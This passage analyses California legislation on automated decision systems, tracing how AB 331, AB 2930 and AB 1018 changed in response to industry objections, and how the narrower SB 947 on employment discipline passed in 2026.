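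| Opt-out or appeal | Alternative process if the tool alone decided and an alternative was feasible | Alternative process in limited cases | Opt-out, correction of data, and appeal | Correction and appeal after an adverse outcome, if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
| Who may sue | People harmed by discrimination; public attorneys for the rest | Public authorities | Attorney General, local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner | Attorney General |
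| Penalties | Up to $10,000 a day for an unfiled assessment; damages in private suits | Up to $25,000 per violation, for discrimination only | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $25,000 per violation, with 60 days to cure |
| Outcome | Held in committee, 18 May 2023 | No Senate floor vote by 31 August 2024 | Passed the Assembly on 2 June 2025, after amendments | No Senate floor vote by 31 August 2026 |

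### AB 2930

AB 2930 kept the core of AB 331. It would have required developers and deployers to assess their tools, and deployers to tell people when a tool was being used. Bauer-Kahan dropped the private right of action and left enforcement to public authorities.

That did not win over the opponents. In an August 2025 letter that TechNet signed, CalChamber and its allies said they had objected to AB 2930, as they had to AB 331, because it covered low-risk software. They also said they had offered in 2024 to sponsor a bill clarifying that algorithmic discrimination is discrimination under existing law. Such a bill would have resolved the question Assemblymember Essayli raised at the 2023 hearing, but it would not have addressed Bauer-Kahan's point about detection.

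The Assembly passed AB 2930, and late in the session the Senate narrowed it to employment. The narrower bill would still have covered the retailer's résumé program, but not a landlord's or a hospital's software. The session ended on 31 August 2024 without a Senate floor vote on it. The coalition had argued in 2023 that each area could justify its own law, and the narrower bill was close to such a law for employment. Its failure suggests that breadth was not the only obstacle, though senators had little time to consider the new text.

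### AB 1018 in 2025

AB 1018 regulated automated decision systems, or ADSs, instead of ADTs. An ADS was a process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issued a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and was "designed or used" to assist or replace human judgment. AB 1018 could therefore cover a general ranking program if it was used on job applicants, whereas coverage under AB 331 had depended on what a company built or modified a tool to do.

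The 10 April 2025 text of AB 1018 already met several of the 2023 objections. It contained no private right of action, and it included the confidentiality rules and the exception for medical emergencies that AB 331 had lacked.

In other ways, AB 1018 would have required more than AB 331. Developers would have had to evaluate each system yearly for accuracy and for likely differences in its effects on protected groups, and an independent auditor would have checked their compliance. A deployer whose system affected at least 6,000 people in three years would have had to hire an auditor to examine the actual results. People could have opted out before a decision and corrected their data or appealed afterward, even if a human had made the final decision. The Assembly privacy committee's staff called the audits "substantial but controversial" and noted that the earlier bills had not included them.

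The Assembly passed AB 1018 50 to 16 on 2 June 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 11 to 2 on 15 July, and the Senate Appropriations Committee released it from the suspense file by a vote of 5 to 2 on 29 August, according to the history in CalMatters' *AB 1018*.

The cost estimates were very different from those for AB 331. The Civil Rights Department expected to need eight positions and about $2.2 million in the first year. That was a small fraction of its 2023 estimate for AB 331, which would have required it to receive every assessment. But public agencies that used ADSs would also have had to comply. The Senate Appropriations Committee put the possible cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year for state agencies and a similar amount for local ones. The University of California's health system alone estimated initial costs of $42 million and about $24 million a year after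 that.

Some of these figures were rough. The State Water Board assumed in its estimate that the definition might include its Excel workbooks. The courts based their estimate, also in the hundreds of millions, on a fear that judges would lose pretrial risk assessment tools because the universities and nonprofits behind them would not bother to comply.

Even so, the committee passed the bill. This makes it harder to believe that cost alone stopped AB 331, which was estimated to cost the state far less. The comparison is rough, because different committees made the two decisions in different budget years.

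On 5 September the Senate exempted some generative AI systems from the bill and shortened its record-keeping period. A week later, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would allow more time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay more to the industry, reporting that its concerns "helped scuttle" the measure. The two accounts are compatible. Newsom could have vetoed the bill even if it had won a floor vote over the industry's objections.

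### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The coalition's letter of 13 August 2025 had 23 signatories, five more than in 2023. Much of it repeated earlier arguments that human decisions are no fairer than automated ones, that any one of the areas covered could have its own law, and that developers and deployers would dispute who was responsible for what. It also reused the examples of business expansion and the appointment calendar.

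The calendar example fit AB 1018 slightly better than it fit AB 331, because AB 1018's definition could cover a tool based on how someone used it. But an ordinary calendar still does not produce scores or recommendations from data analysis. The letter also gave the example of a climate model that suggests ways to reduce emissions, which has even less to do with decisions about a particular person.

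The complaint about fines had strengthened more. In 2023, the coalition feared that the state would multiply a fine by the number of people affected, although AB 331 based its fine on the number of days. AB 1018 allowed up to $25,000 for a violation of any provision and did not explain how to count most violations. If the retailer sent a defective notice to 1,000 applicants and a court treated each notice as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million. The privacy committee's staff had conceded in April that the term "violation" might need clarifying.

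Other objections had shrunk or disappeared because Bauer-Kahan had accepted them. The coalition thanked her for leaving out private lawsuits and for the Public Records Act exemption, though it wanted stricter confidentiality. It also acknowledged that the July amendments had deleted the right to opt out. (Several pages later, the letter still attacks that right as if it were in the bill.)

The letter's heading labeled AB 1018 a "cost driver," a term the 2023 letter had not used for AB 331. The label rested mainly on the audits. The coalition argued that few firms could do them, so fees would rise and businesses would pass the expense on to consumers. This is plausible for a new and mandatory service, but the coalition did not estimate the price of an audit. Its stronger point was that the bill set no standard of care for auditors, who would have had access to sensitive information about a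 developer's product.

The coalition also objected to the bill's definition of disparate impact as any "differential effect" on a protected group. Courts generally require more than a difference, so an assessment could report a disparate impact where a court would find no discrimination. Under the July text, the definition applied only to internal compliance and did not change civil rights law. That seems an adequate answer, since an assessment is more useful if it records differences before anyone decides whether they are justified.

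The best new argument came from staffing agencies. A recruiter may search a database or the internet for keywords and get thousands of résumés, many from people who never applied for the job. The agency cannot notify all of them beforehand because it finds them through the search, and sending each one an explanation afterward would be impractical. The July amendments allowed notice by automatic reply, but that does not reach someone who has never contacted the agency.

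The coalition's demands had also grown. It wanted the bill to exempt businesses with up to 100 employees and to cover only systems that fully replace human decisions. The second change would have made the law easy to avoid. A retailer could have told a recruiter to approve a program's twenty top-ranked applicants without reading the other applications, then argued that a human was involved.

TechNet's 2023 point about overlapping rules had become more concrete. The Civil Rights Council's employment rules on ADSs were due to take effect on 1 October 2025, and the privacy agency had submitted its rules for final approval. Besides objecting to duplication, the coalition now accused the agencies of getting ahead of the Legislature and wanted AB 1018 to restrain them, along with cities and counties. In 2023, TechNet had instead used those rulemakings as its reason for caution about AB 331, so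 the two positions differ on who should write the rules, though both favor having fewer of them.

### The 2026 amendments

The Senate took AB 1018 off its inactive file on 21 August 2026 and amended it that day and again on 28 August. The first amendments removed the assessments and audits and cut the list of areas to seven: employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, government benefits and insurance. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), even the Orange County Business Council, an opponent, described the bill as substantially narrower.

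Under the 28 August text, the software company would have had to give the retailer instructions for each intended use of its résumé program, explain whether the retailer could retrain it, and provide the technical information needed to comply. The company would not have had to test the program or disclose any test results.

The retailer would have had to post a general notice that it used the program. After an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, a deployer would normally have had 30 days to describe the system's role and explain how to request details, including the personal characteristics the system had measured. Deployers with more than 25 employees would also have had to let people correct their data and appeal.

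The duty to explain an adverse outcome did not apply to "the sorting by a covered ADS of resumes based on bona fide occupational qualifications." This exception solved the staffing agencies' problem, but it probably also excused the retailer from explaining most of the résumé program's rejections. Rejected applicants could still have appealed. However, many might never have known about that right, because the amendments of 28 August deleted the requirement to mention it in the general notice.

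In 2025, the privacy committee's staff had raised another problem with appeals. The retailer may be unable to reverse a mistaken rejection if it has already hired someone else. The 28 August text required a deployer to fix a decision after a data correction only "if feasible," but the rule on appeals did not include those words.

Many of the changes closely matched the coalition's requests. Only the Attorney General could sue, and usually had to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, as the coalition had proposed. Unlike the one in AB 331, this right to cure could prevent the whole lawsuit and required no promise about future conduct. It did not protect knowing or repeat violators, and it was set to expire in 2030. Courts could also consider whether a violation was willful and how large the defendant was, factors AB 331 had not included for its fines.

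The new scope addressed the coalition's examples. A covered system now had to use personal information to evaluate a particular person or predict something about them, which excluded forecasts of whether a shop should expand. The text also excluded spreadsheets and the access management tools that had worried BSA. It still covered work schedules, so BSA's complaint about shift-scheduling software still applied.

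AB 1018 partly addressed Nitake's 2023 objection. If another law already required a substantially similar notice, a deployer could use that notice for AB 1018 too. But the bill left the privacy agency's rules in force and did not override local rules. The objection TechNet had raised in its own name was among the least fully resolved of the main objections from 2023.

Supporters gave up a lot, because an appeal does not replace an assessment. An applicant who appeals learns only about one decision and does not find out how the program treats women or older people in general. The bill would barely have affected the hospital algorithm from the *Science* study, because it exempted most health care providers from everything except the general notice in decisions about care.

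The concessions also did not match the coalition's stated priorities. In 2025 it had said that developers were fully competent to assess their own systems and that many businesses already did. It had called the notice and appeal provisions "untenable" and wanted them deleted. Bauer-Kahan's final text removed both self-assessment and the audits but kept a reduced form of notice and appeal.

The amendments did not visibly win over the bill's opponents. The Senate's floor analysis of 30 August listed more than 80 of them, including TechNet. The Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, called the recent amendments "a small step in the right direction" but still objected to the cost of notices, appeals and staff training. Some opponents were public bodies, including Los Angeles County, the University of California and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts.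 The analysis came two days after the last amendments, so some groups may not have had time to reconsider.

The bill lost a sponsor. The analysis of the 21 August text named the Service Employees International Union's California council and TechEquity Action as joint sponsors, while that of 30 August named only TechEquity. The union remained on the list of supporters.

In the last recorded action on AB 1018, on 30 August, the Senate ordered the bill to third reading, the stage at which the full chamber votes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for 31 August and 1 September lists Senate votes on many other Assembly bills but has no entry for AB 1018. The bill therefore died with the session, without a vote in the full Senate. Late amendments may have contributed. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the amendments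 of 28 August left only the last day of the session for a Senate vote, and the Assembly would still have had to approve the Senate's changes.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

A narrower bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, succeeded in the same session. It forbids employers to rely solely on an ADS to discipline or fire someone. When an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson knew of no other state with such a ban. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 947*, 2026), and Newsom signed it (Alajaji, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, 2026).

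SB 947 resembles the approach the coalition recommended in 2025, since it deals with one area and is strictest where software replaces human judgment entirely. It goes further by regulating decisions in which a human takes part. Its rules on discipline and firing do not apply to hiring, so the retailer can still use its program to rank applicants but cannot let software alone decide which employees to dismiss.
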